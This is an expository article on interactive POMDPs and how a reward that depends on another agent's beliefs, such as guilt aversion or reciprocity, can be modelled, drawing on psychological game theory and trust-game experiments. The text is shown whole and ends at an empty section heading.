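# Interactive POMDPs and rewards that depend on other agents' beliefs

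## How an interactive POMDP represents other agents

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP) is a mathematical model of how an agent plans when it shares its world with other agents. The agent assigns probabilities to physical facts it cannot see and to what the other agents believe and want. Suppose a woman forgets to phone her father one Sunday evening. She feels guilty if he was waiting for the call but hardly minds if he wasn't expecting one, even though the missed call is the same event in both cases. Can an I-POMDP give an agent a motive like hers, whose strength depends on what somebody else believes, and how much computation would that take?

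Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced the I-POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, and it is still in use. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) notes that one current approach uses I-POMDPs for the higher levels of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) used an I-POMDP to let a software learner track what its human teacher believed the learner had understood.

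### Planning with a hidden state

An ordinary POMDP describes a single agent that observes its world imperfectly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) motivates the model with a robot in an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots, and many corridors look alike. It may be almost sure that it is in a north-east corner but not know which floor it is on.

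The model has six parts. S is the set of world states, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate payoff. Ω is the set of observations the agent may receive, and the observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′.

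Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. Remembering only the most probable state would not be enough. A lost robot should sometimes stop and look for a landmark, and it can recognise such moments only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = β O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

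The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and β scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The value of a belief is the most reward the agent can expect from it onwards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the value satisfies

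U(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) U(b′) }

where the first sum runs over states, the second over observations, and b′ is the belief that follows from a and o. The second term already includes the benefit of knowing more, so a POMDP needs no separate rule for gathering information.

The standard small example is the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game resets with the tiger behind a random door.

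An agent that opens a door with no information has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so it does better to listen. One growl from the left raises its probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. If p is that probability and the agent has one move left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 110p − 100, which exceeds the −1 for listening only when p is above 0.9. The expected reward is −6.5 after one growl and about 6.7 after two. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the problem for an unlimited number of moves and found that the best plan from a 50:50 start is to listen until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two.

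Most exact POMDP algorithms rely on the value function being piecewise linear and convex, as it is in this example. With one move left, the agent has three options, worth 110p − 100 (open right), 10 − 110p (open left) and −1 (listen). Each value is a straight line in p, and the value function is the highest of the three lines at each p. It is −1 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and rises to 10 at p = 0 and p = 1. The function is piecewise linear because it consists of straight segments, and convex because the maximum of a set of lines never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. With more moves left, the agent chooses among conditional plans, in which later actions depend on what it hears. The value of each plan is still linear in the belief, since it is an average of what the plan would earn in each state, weighted by b.

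Here the reward depends on the state, and the belief only supplies the weights for averaging rewards across states. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can seem to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the weighted average is its true expected reward.

### Putting the other agent into the state

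An ordinary POMDP can represent a second agent only as noise. In a two-player tiger game, agent i could allow for agent j by adding to T a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out two drawbacks. The information from growls goes out of date faster, because j may have opened a door between one growl and the next. Agent i also never learns anything about j, however long they play, because the noise stays the same. A more basic problem for modeling guilt is that noise has no expectations for i to disappoint.

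An I-POMDP represents other agents by enlarging the state. For agent i, it consists of ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ and Rᵢ, and the important change from an ordinary POMDP is ISᵢ, the set of interactive states. Each interactive state is a pair (s, mⱼ) of a physical state s and a model mⱼ of agent j. With more than two agents, the interactive state contains a model of each of the others.

A model of j has three components: the observations j has made so far, a function that maps any such history to probabilities for j's next action, and a description of how the environment produces j's observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a model subintentional if it predicts j's behaviour without reference to beliefs or aims. The simplest such model gives all of j's actions equal probability. In another, called fictitious play, i assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed distribution, which i has to learn.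 A finite state controller (a small machine that switches between a few internal states as observations arrive) can produce more complex behaviour.

An intentional model treats j as a rational planner with its own belief and preferences. It consists of j's type, which is j's belief and frame. The frame contains everything else that determines j's choices: its actions, its possible observations, its transition, observation and reward functions, and its optimality criterion, which is the rule for adding up rewards over time. "Type" has the same meaning in the theory of Bayesian games, where a type contains all the private information relevant to a player's decision.

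In the missed-call example, the father's frame includes how much he enjoys hearing from his daughter, and his belief includes the probability he gave to the phone ringing that evening. A father who was nearly certain of a call has a different type from one who gave it a one-in-ten chance, even if they share a frame. For the daughter, these are two different interactive states with the same physical state.

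A is now the set of joint actions, one by i and one by j, because both agents may alter the world. The transition function Tᵢ and the observation function Oᵢ depend on the physical state and the joint action. The reward Rᵢ assigns a number to every combination of an interactive state and a joint action, so it may depend on j's model as well as the physical state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention this in passing and add that "usually only the physical state will matter". Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, repeat the remark almost word for word. This is true of their two-agent tiger game, where i's reward depends on its own action and the tiger's position, and j matters only because the tiger moves when j opens a door. Guilt is one exception, because the reward has to vary with what j expected.

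### What agent i can neither change nor see

Two assumptions keep the agents separate. The first, model non-manipulability, is that no action by i changes j's model directly, so Tᵢ describes only changes in the physical state. Agent i can still influence what j believes, but only by changing something that j then observes. The daughter cannot directly lower her father's expectation of a call, but she can message him at noon to warn him that she will be busy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also let one agent affect how well another can see or hear, by counting the factors involved as part of the physical state.

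Under the second assumption, model non-observability, i never sees j's model. Agent i has to infer j's beliefs and preferences from observations that depend on the physical state and the joint action. It also might not see j's actions, which are public in many game-theoretic models. In the two-agent tiger game, for example, a door creaks when j opens it, and i hears the creak correctly 90% of the time.

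If i's reward depends on j's beliefs, i therefore never learns for certain how large its reward was. It can still plan, because planning requires only the average of the reward over the interactive states that i thinks possible. The same is true of a POMDP agent whose reward depends on a hidden physical state.

### Updating a belief about somebody who also has beliefs

Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states. To update it, i does everything a POMDP agent does and also simulates j. For each model of j it considers possible, i first predicts j's action. If the model is intentional, this requires solving j's own planning problem, and i assigns equal probability to j's optimal actions and zero to all others. Agent i then works out how the physical state may have changed, given both agents' actions. For each possible new state, it considers what j might have observed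 and computes the belief j would hold after each observation. Finally, i reweights these possibilities by how well they fit its own observation.

For intentional models, the formula of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi puts these steps together:

bᵢ′(s′, θⱼ′) = β Σ bᵢ(s, θⱼ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ) Tᵢ(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

Here θⱼ is j's old type, with belief bⱼ, and θⱼ′ is the new type, with belief bⱼ′ and the same frame. The joint action a consists of aᵢ and aⱼ. The three sums run over old interactive states, j's actions and j's observations. The last factor, τ, equals 1 if j would arrive at exactly the belief bⱼ′ after starting from bⱼ, doing aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. A subintentional model has no belief to revise, so i adds the new observation to j's history.

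The tiger game illustrates the formula. Suppose i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has no idea either. Agent i listens. It solves j's problem at a belief of 0.5 and finds that j will listen too. Agent j's probability for "left" becomes 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which growl j hears, and j is more likely to hear the growl from the tiger's true side. This gives four interactive states, with the probabilities in the third column below. Then i hears a growl from the left and no creak, and Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities in the last column.

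| Tiger's position | j's probability for "left" | i's belief before its own observation | i's belief after hearing a growl on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now gives the left door a probability of 0.85, as a lone agent would. Before hearing the growl, i thought j was equally likely to lean left or right. Now it gives a probability of 0.745 to j's leaning left, even though it has not heard j do anything. The growl is evidence about the tiger, and therefore about what j probably heard. An agent with a guilt term would have to estimate j's expectations in the same indirect way.

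Choosing an action works much as before. Write x for an interactive state (s, mⱼ). The expected immediate reward for action aᵢ in x averages over what j may do:

ERᵢ(x, aᵢ) = Σ Rᵢ(x, aᵢ, aⱼ) Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ)

and the value of i's type, that is, of its belief given its frame, is

U(θᵢ) = max over aᵢ of { Σ bᵢ(x) ERᵢ(x, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pr(oᵢ | aᵢ, bᵢ) U(θᵢ′) }

where θᵢ′ is i's type after the update.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the I-POMDP with the cruder approach of treating j as noise. With one move left in the tiger game, the two methods give the same value. With two moves left, the I-POMDP does better because i can account for j behaving differently on its last move. With three, i also gains from tracking j's beliefs. In one case, i predicts that j will listen on the second move with probability of about 0.97, while the noise model keeps that probability at 0.8. If i hears the creak of j opening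 a door, it infers that the tiger has probably moved and that j, no longer knowing where the tiger is, will open neither door for the next two moves. Two growls from the same side are then enough for i to open the other door, even if i was at first fairly confident that the tiger was behind it.

### Levels of nesting

If j is a rational planner, j has beliefs about i, who has beliefs about j, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that with infinite nesting, the update and the best action are computable only asymptotically, meaning that a program can get closer and closer to the answer but may never reach it. They therefore build a finitely nested version from the bottom up.

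At level 0, an agent's belief covers physical states and nothing else. A level-0 agent is an ordinary POMDP agent that treats everybody else's actions as noise. The level-0 models of j are its level-0 types together with the subintentional models. A level-1 agent i has beliefs over physical states and level-0 models of j, a level-2 agent has beliefs over physical states and models of j up to level 1, and the pattern continues. If IS(l) stands for the interactive states of a level-l agent and M(l) for the models of the other agent up to level l, the construction is

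IS(0) = S, and IS(l) = S × M(l − 1) for every l from 1 upwards.

Each M(l) contains all the models from the levels below it, so a level-2 agent can allow for the possibility that j is a level-0 agent, which does not model other agents. In their later paper, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz simplify this by using intentional models from the level directly below.

Their examples from the tiger game show what such beliefs look like. A level-0 belief is a single number, such as a 0.7 probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely i thinks each possible value of j's number is. If both curves are flat, i knows nothing about the tiger or about j's opinion. Agent i can also be at 50:50 about the tiger but believe that j probably knows where it is. In that case, the curve for "left" has most of its weight where j's number is high,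 and the curve for "right" has most of its weight where j's number is low.

I-POMDP levels are numbered differently from the orders of belief used in psychology and game theory. A first-order belief is about states or actions, and a second-order belief is about someone else's first-order belief. A level-1 agent i therefore already holds second-order beliefs, about what agent j believes about the world. A level-2 agent also holds third-order beliefs, about what j thinks i believes. Callaghan and colleagues built a level-2 learner, though they describe it as having a second-order theory of mind.

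The computation always stops because the construction is finite. To update its belief, a level-2 agent has to run j's level-1 update, which requires a level-0 update, and that is an ordinary POMDP update. But the number of POMDPs to solve grows quickly with the level, and an agent of any finite level may mispredict one that reasons more deeply.

### Which POMDP results survive

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that three useful facts about POMDPs still hold for interactive POMDPs. The first is sufficiency, meaning that i's current belief over interactive states contains everything in its past observations that bears on the future, so a planner can discard the history and keep only the belief. This is useful for modeling a motive like guilt, because the belief already includes i's current estimate of what j expects, and i need not remember the remarks or gestures that led to it.

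The second result concerns value iteration, the standard way of solving such problems, which starts from any bounded guess at the value function and repeatedly applies the value equation to it. For a finitely nested I-POMDP with discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges to the same value function from any starting guess. If no reward is larger than 100 in size and γ is 0.9, then 66 rounds starting from zero bring every value to within 1 of its true value. The number of rounds needed can be calculated in advance, though each round may take a lot of computation.

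For any finite number of moves, the value function is also piecewise linear and convex, as in a POMDP. As in the one-agent tiger problem, it is the upper edge of a collection of linear pieces, each belonging to one conditional plan. A planner can therefore compare plans instead of computing a separate value for every possible belief. The comparison is harder than in a POMDP, though, because the planner needs each plan's value in every interactive state, and there may be a continuum of those states even when the tiger can be in only two places.

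None of these proofs requires the reward to be independent of j's model. Convergence requires bounded rewards. The proof of piecewise linearity starts from the expected immediate reward, Σ bᵢ(x) ERᵢ(x, aᵢ), which is linear in bᵢ no matter how ERᵢ varies with the model in x. All three results therefore still hold when the reward depends on j's beliefs. If the reward depended on bᵢ itself, the sum would in general no longer be linear in bᵢ, because bᵢ would appear in the reward as well as in the weights.

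## What guilt and reciprocity require of a reward

Whether a motive fits into an I-POMDP depends on which beliefs it responds to. Economists have identified these beliefs for guilt and reciprocity using psychological games, in which utilities depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) generalized them. In one of its examples, a taxi passenger tips what she thinks the driver expects because she would feel guilty giving less.

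In an ordinary game, player i's utility is a function uᵢ(z), where z is a complete course of play. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti replaced it with uᵢ(z, μᵢ), where μᵢ is i's beliefs, before play begins, about the other players' strategies, about their beliefs about strategies, and so on. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use uᵢ(z, μ, s₋ᵢ), where μ contains every player's beliefs at every point in the game and s₋ᵢ contains the other players' plans. Guilt can depend on all of these additions, even in a very small game.

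### The trust game

A truster and a trustee start with 2 units of money between them. If the truster chooses Out, they split it. If she chooses In, the money doubles and the trustee decides whether to share it or keep it all.

| Course of play | Truster's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 1 |
| In, then Share | 2 | 2 |
| In, then Keep | 0 | 4 |

Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, analysed the game with these payoffs. The trustee is agent i, whose reward is being designed, and the truster is agent j. The truster believes with probability α that the trustee will share if she chooses In. A truster who cares only about money expects 2α from In and 1 from Out, so she chooses In when α is above 0.5. A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything. If the truster foresees this, she chooses Out, and they get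 1 each instead of the 2 each they could have had.

Suppose the trustee shares when the truster confidently expected him to, but keeps the money when she chose In despite thinking he was unlikely to share. The monetary payoffs are the same in both cases, and only α differs. No ordinary utility function can describe this behavior, because it would have to assign In-Keep a single number that is below his utility for In-Share in the first case and above it in the second.

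Payoffs in a Bayesian game can also depend on something hidden, but it is a fact settled before play, such as a player's ability or taste. The probability α, by contrast, is a belief about what the trustee will do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that the analyst has to derive such beliefs together with the behaviour they concern, for instance by requiring the two to match, as in a psychological equilibrium.

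### Simple guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg, in *Guilt in Games* (2007), defined two kinds of guilt. With simple guilt, agent i dislikes leaving j with less than j expected. Write mᵢ and mⱼ for the two material payoffs, and Eⱼ[mⱼ] for the payoff j expected before play began. Agent j's disappointment is

Dⱼ = max{0, Eⱼ[mⱼ] − mⱼ}

Some of this may be beyond i's control. The definition therefore subtracts the smallest disappointment that i could have brought about, given what everyone else did and how any chance events turned out:

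Gᵢⱼ = Dⱼ − (minimum of Dⱼ over i's strategies)

uᵢ = mᵢ − θ Gᵢⱼ

The number θ ≥ 0 is i's guilt sensitivity, or how much money i would give up to spare j one unit of disappointment. Subtracting the minimum stops i from feeling guilty about other people's behaviour. It never changes i's best choice, because the minimum is the same whatever i does.

In the trust game, a truster who plans to go in expects 2α. If the trustee keeps the money, she gets nothing and her disappointment is 2α. If he shares, she gets 2, which is at least what she expected. His utility is therefore 2 from Share and 4 − 2θα from Keep, so he shares when θα is above 1. With θ = 2, keeping is worth 0.8 to him if the truster was 80% sure he would share and 2.8 if she was 30% sure, so he shares only in the first case.

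The trustee cannot see α, but because his utility is linear in α, he can use his average estimate of it, β, and share when θβ is above 1. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that writing the guilt term with either α or β gives the same choices. They see an advantage in using α because it keeps what the trustee cares about separate from what he knows.

The trustee has to update his estimate β after seeing In. He can reason that a self-interested truster would have stayed out unless α was at least 0.5, so β must be at least 0.5 too. If θ is above 2, he will then share. A truster who follows the same reasoning will choose In fully expecting him to share, which strengthens the trustee's motive further. The 1989 theory cannot represent this argument because its utilities contain only beliefs from before the game.

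The truster's disappointment also depends on what she planned to do herself. If she gave probability p to going in, her initial expected payoff was (1 − p) + 2αp. A trustee who sees In will usually infer that she planned it, so he sets p to 1. But Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a variant in which the truster can throw away her share afterwards. If she planned to do that from the start, she expected nothing, so the trustee can keep the money without disappointing her and has no reason for guilt, whatever α is.

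### Guilt from blame

The daughter who forgot to phone her father may care less about his disappointment than about what he thinks of her. If he supposes that she had no idea he was waiting, he will be just as disappointed but will blame her less. Guilt from blame is a dislike of being held responsible in this way. To define it, Battigalli and Dufwenberg first compute how far i expected to let j down, given i's strategy and i's beliefs at the start:

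G⁰ᵢⱼ = Eᵢ[Gᵢⱼ]

Agent j cannot observe this quantity but can estimate it at the end of the game from what has happened. The estimate is j's blame, and i's utility is

uᵢ = mᵢ − θ Eⱼ[G⁰ᵢⱼ | what j has observed]

Suppose the trustee knew α and, before play, thought the truster would go in with probability q. If he planned to keep the money, he expected to let her down by 2αq on average. If she sees him keep it and estimates q correctly, she blames him by that amount. If he shares, she doesn't blame him. He therefore shares when θαq is above 1, which is a stricter condition than the one for simple guilt unless q is 1. If he was certain she would stay out, q is 0 and she doesn't blame him even if he keeps the money, because he never expected his plan to hurt her, but his simple guilt would still be 2α.

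Guilt from blame also depends on what j can find out. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. A lone thief gets all of it, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo sees only that her money has gone. Suppose everyone expects Ann and Bob to abstain, and let θ be 1.5 for both. With simple guilt, Ann would gain 2 by stealing but lose 1.5 × 2 = 3 to guilt, so she abstains, and Bob does the same. With guilt from blame, Cleo divides her suspicion between them, and at least one of them can expect no more than half of it. That person would gain 2 by stealing and lose at most 1.5 to guilt, so he or she steals.

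### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is a motive to be kind to people one believes are kind and unkind to those one believes are unkind. Rabin modeled it in 1993 for normal-form games, which leave out the order of moves. As *Modelling Kindness* (2018) explains, Rabin measured the kindness of a choice by the payoff a player expects it to give the other person, minus an "equitable payoff" halfway between the least and the most the player could have given. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, in *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (2004), extended the theory to games in which people move in turn and can revise their opinion of each other's kindness as they play.

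In the version that Battigalli and colleagues use, j's kindness to i and i's utility are

Kⱼ = Eⱼ[mᵢ] − ½ (highest Eⱼ[mᵢ] + lowest Eⱼ[mᵢ])

uᵢ = mᵢ + Y Kⱼ mⱼ

where the highest and lowest values are taken over the actions open to j, and Y is i's reciprocity weight. When Kⱼ is positive, i will give up money to raise j's payoff. When it is negative, i will give up money to lower it.

A truster who goes in expects the trustee to receive 2α + 4(1 − α) = 4 − 2α. Staying out would give the trustee 1. The equitable payoff is the average of these, 2.5 − α, so the kindness of In is 1.5 − α. The trustee's utility is 2 + 2Y(1.5 − α) from Share and 4 from Keep, so he shares when Y(1.5 − α) is above 1.

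The truster's kindness falls as α rises. If α is near 0, she expects to give the trustee 4 and get nothing back, which is very generous. If α is near 1, she expects to double her own money and give him only 2. Going in is always somewhat kind in this game, because 1.5 − α never falls below 0.5. A trustee with Y above 2 therefore shares regardless of what he thinks α is, and one with Y below 2/3 always keeps the money.

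Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's original formula multiplies j's kindness by i's kindness in return, which is 1 for Share and −1 for Keep. The utilities become 2 + Y(1.5 − α) for Share and 4 − Y(1.5 − α) for Keep, and the condition for sharing is the same.

Reciprocity also depends on options that nobody took. Suppose Out had given the trustee 3 instead of 1, and α is 0.8. In gives the trustee an expected payoff of 2.4 and the equitable payoff is 2.7, so the kindness of In is −0.3. In is now unkind, although it still leads to the same choice between the same payoffs. The trustee's simple guilt from keeping the money is still 1.6θ. Battigalli and colleagues therefore class reciprocity as game-dependent and simple guilt as game-independent. A modeler can write down simple guilt from payoffs and beliefs about payoffs, but needs the list of j's alternatives to write down kindness.

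### Opposite responses to the same belief

The table compares a guilt-averse trustee with θ = 1.5 and a reciprocal one with Y = 1.2. The last two columns give the utility of sharing minus the utility of keeping, so the trustee shares when the number is positive.

| α | Disappointment after Keep | Kindness of In | Net gain from sharing, guilt | Net gain from sharing, reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
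| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.80 |

Both trustees switch their choice at α = 2/3, but in opposite directions. A signal that the truster is confident will therefore make one agent more cooperative and the other less, so a designer who wants an agent to honour trust has to decide which motive to give it.

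A trustee may also have both motives. If the two terms are added, he shares when θα + Y(1.5 − α) is above 1. When θ and Y are equal, α cancels out, and he behaves as if he did not care what the truster expected, even if both motives are strong. *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2024) combines the motives similarly but makes guilt grow with the square of disappointment. Guilt is then weak when α is low and strong when it is high, so his generosity can first fall and then rise as α increases.

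Altruism and inequity aversion can also make the trustee share, but α plays no part in either. An altruist has utility mᵢ + w mⱼ. Sharing costs the trustee 2 and gives the truster 2, so he shares when w is above 1. Inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt modeled in 1999, is a dislike of unequal payoffs:

uᵢ = mᵢ − a max{mⱼ − mᵢ, 0} − b max{mᵢ − mⱼ, 0}

Here a measures i's dislike of being behind and b measures i's dislike of being ahead. Keeping the money is worth 4 − 4b and sharing is worth 2, so the trustee shares when b is above 0.5. An ordinary reward function can represent both motives, because each outcome has a fixed value under them.

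The requirements of each motive are as follows.

| Motive | Belief of j's in the reward | What the belief is about | When j holds it | What i has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guilt | First-order | i's action and j's own plan, which give the payoff j expected | Before play | j's first-order belief, using an updated second-order belief |
| Guilt from blame | Up to third-order | What i planned, and how much i expected the plan to disappoint j | At the end, after j's last observation | j's third-order belief, using a fourth-order belief |
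| Reciprocity | First-order | i's action and j's own plan, which give the payoff j intended for i, compared with j's alternatives | When j acts | j's first-order belief, using an updated second-order belief |
| Altruism, inequity aversion | None | – | – | Payoffs only |

### What experiments have found

Early experiments asked trustees what they thought trusters expected and compared the answers with what the trustees did. In a trust game that Charness and Dufwenberg ran in 2006, trustees who cooperated put the trusters' expectation of cooperation at 54.2% on average, while those who didn't cooperate put it at 39.6%. Guilt aversion predicts this difference, but it could also come from a false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. A trustee who plans to cooperate for some other reason may assume that everybody expects cooperation.

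*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) removed this possibility by telling each decision-maker their partner's guess. The partners did not know that anyone would pass on their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In the first, one person divided 120 kronor with another. The second was a trust game in which the trustee could return part of a fivefold gain, and the third closely followed the game of Charness and Dufwenberg.

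The correlation between the partner's guess and the decision-maker's generosity was −0.075 in the first experiment (84 pairs), 0.085 in the second (88 pairs) and −0.071 in the third (44 pairs). None was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, the partners of trustees who cooperated guessed 41.6% on average, slightly less than the 45.7% guessed by the partners of trustees who did not. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion had little or no effect on these students, and that false consensus may explain the earlier findings.

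A correlation near zero could also arise if some people were guilt-averse and others reciprocal. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal*, tested this with 180 students in Australia. A truster could send $3, which became $15, but the trustee could return money only if a random draw allowed the game to continue. The chance of continuing was 50%, 70% or 90%, and each trustee made a decision for all three. At a lower chance, the truster expects less back, so a guilt-averse trustee should return less and a reciprocal trustee more. Impartial observers' guesses implied that the truster's expected return rose from $1.86 at 50% to $3.67 at 90%, so the manipulation seems to have changed expectations as intended.

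The average amount returned hardly changed, at $3.3, $3.6 and $3.6. After setting aside the 27% of trustees who returned almost nothing, Engler and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted the rest into 46% guilt-averse, 27% reciprocal and 29% altruistic. But both belief-dependent groups, the guilt-averse and the reciprocal, responded only weakly to the change in expectations, so opposing motives do not seem to explain the missing correlation, although the method may have lacked the power to detect them.

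Attanasi and colleagues found much stronger signs of guilt in an experiment with 320 students in Milan, which used the payoffs in the table above, in euros. They asked each of the 160 trustees to imagine having kept the €4 and to state how much they would pay back for each of 11 possible values of α. Guilt was the main motive for 55% of trustees, whose paybacks rose with α, and reciprocity for 16%, whose paybacks fell. For another 5%, paybacks fell and then rose as α increased. The remaining trustees would pay back either nothing (15% of all trustees) or much the same amount whatever α was (9%), as an inequity-averse person might.

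The questionnaire was hypothetical and unpaid, and a list of 11 expectations may encourage people to vary their answers. In a test with real money, however, the experimenters showed the truster the trustee's answers before the two played, in 80 pairs. Trustees whom the model classed as highly guilt-averse shared 46 percentage points more often than the others. That comparison is partly between generous and selfish people, because the low-guilt group included everyone who would pay back nothing. For 58 pairs, the theory predicted both players' choices without assuming an equilibrium, and 60% of those predictions were correct, compared with 25% for random guessing.

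Simple guilt depends on the payoff j expected to receive. In *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) used three-player trust games to vary whether the player with the expectation could lose anything. They found that trustees responded to a co-player's belief about what the trustees would do even when only a third player could be hurt. A reward based on Dⱼ alone would leave out part of these trustees' motive.

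*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2024) compared guilt with inequity aversion by changing the truster's payoffs instead of the trustee's information. In the control game, the truster and trustee got €4 each for Out, €8 each for In-Share, and €0 and €11 respectively for In-Keep. The treatment doubled the truster's payoffs, to €8 for Out and €16 for In-Share, and left the trustee's the same. This should make a guilt-averse trustee more willing to share, because keeping now disappoints a truster with a given α twice as much. With the formulas above, he shares when θβ is above 3/8 in the control and above 3/16 in the treatment. An inequity-averse trustee becomes less willing, because sharing now leaves him €8 behind the truster. He shares when b is above 3/11 in the control and above (3 + 8a)/11 in the treatment.

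Sharing fell from 44% to 20%, as inequity aversion predicts. The published version, Stringhi (2026), covers 64 trustees over eight rounds and reports what they thought the trusters expected. Their average estimate of α fell from 0.35 to 0.20. At those averages, the expected disappointment from keeping the money was €2.80 in the control and €3.20 in the treatment, so the lower expectations offset most of the effect of the higher stakes. Guilt aversion would still predict slightly more sharing, so it cannot by itself explain the fall.

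## Writing guilt as a reward on interactive states

An I-POMDP can represent simple guilt if its reward may depend on j's model, if that model determines what payoff j expected, and if guilt depends only on this expectation and the outcome. Game theorists and I-POMDP researchers both use the symbol mⱼ, so from here on mⱼ is j's model, and πᵢ and πⱼ are the two material payoffs. If e(mⱼ) is the payoff that an agent with model mⱼ expects, agent i's reward is

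Rᵢ(s, mⱼ, a) = πᵢ(s, a) − θ max{0, e(mⱼ) − πⱼ(s, a)}

where s is the physical state, a is the joint action and θ is i's guilt sensitivity. The formula leaves out the unavoidable disappointment that Battigalli and Dufwenberg subtract, because it never changes i's best choice.

### A reward that varies with j's model

The first condition holds because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let the reward depend on j's model, though they add that "usually only the physical state will matter". Value iteration also requires the guilt term to be bounded, which it is whenever the material payoffs are bounded.

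Some later versions of the framework define the reward more narrowly. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) restates the I-POMDP with a reward that depends only on the physical state and the joint action. Like an ordinary utility function, such a reward can't express guilt, because it doesn't depend on what the other agent believes. A designer who wants to include guilt in the reward has to start from the 2005 version.

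### What j's model implies about j's expectations

In game theory, a player's type doesn't always contain the expectation that guilt depends on. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) worked out when an ordinary Bayesian game can represent a motive that depends on someone else's beliefs. In one of their examples, a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question, and the student has no idea of the answer. The payoff is −2 for passing and 5 for a correct guess. For a wrong guess, it is −5 if a classmate doesn't know the answer either and −15 if the classmate does. The expected payoff of guessing is therefore 0 in front of an ignorant classmate and −5 in front of a knowledgeable one, so the student does better to guess in the first case and pass in the second. The game can represent this fear of embarrassment because the correct answer is part of the state of the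 world, types include beliefs about that state, and payoffs may depend on types.

An ordinary Bayesian game can't represent guilt or surprise, because its states don't include anyone's strategy. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore added an intended strategy to each type, so that a belief about a player's type is also a belief about what the player intends to do. They proved that every psychological game has an equivalent game of this kind.

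An I-POMDP already links types to actions in a similar way. If j models i, j's belief assigns probabilities to models of i, and each model predicts what i will do. A truster might think there is a 60% chance that the trustee is an altruist who would share and a 40% chance that he cares only about money, so her α is 0.6. Her type also determines whether she plans to go in, so a designer can calculate her expected payoff from her type. A level-0 truster has no model of the trustee. Her α is a fixed noise probability in her frame, so it is still part of her model, but she can't revise it.

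The calculation requires her material payoff, which may differ from the reward function in her frame. Consider a truster with an α of 0.8 who values each unit the trustee receives at half a unit of her own. Her expected utility from In is 2.8, made up of 1.6 for her own money and 1.2 for his. If he keeps everything, her utility is 2, which is half of his 4 units. He has let her down by 0.8 in utility but by 1.6 in money, the measure used in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition. Agent i therefore needs a record of what each outcome pays j, separate from the values it computes to predict j's choices.

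### Uncertain outcomes and repeated payoffs

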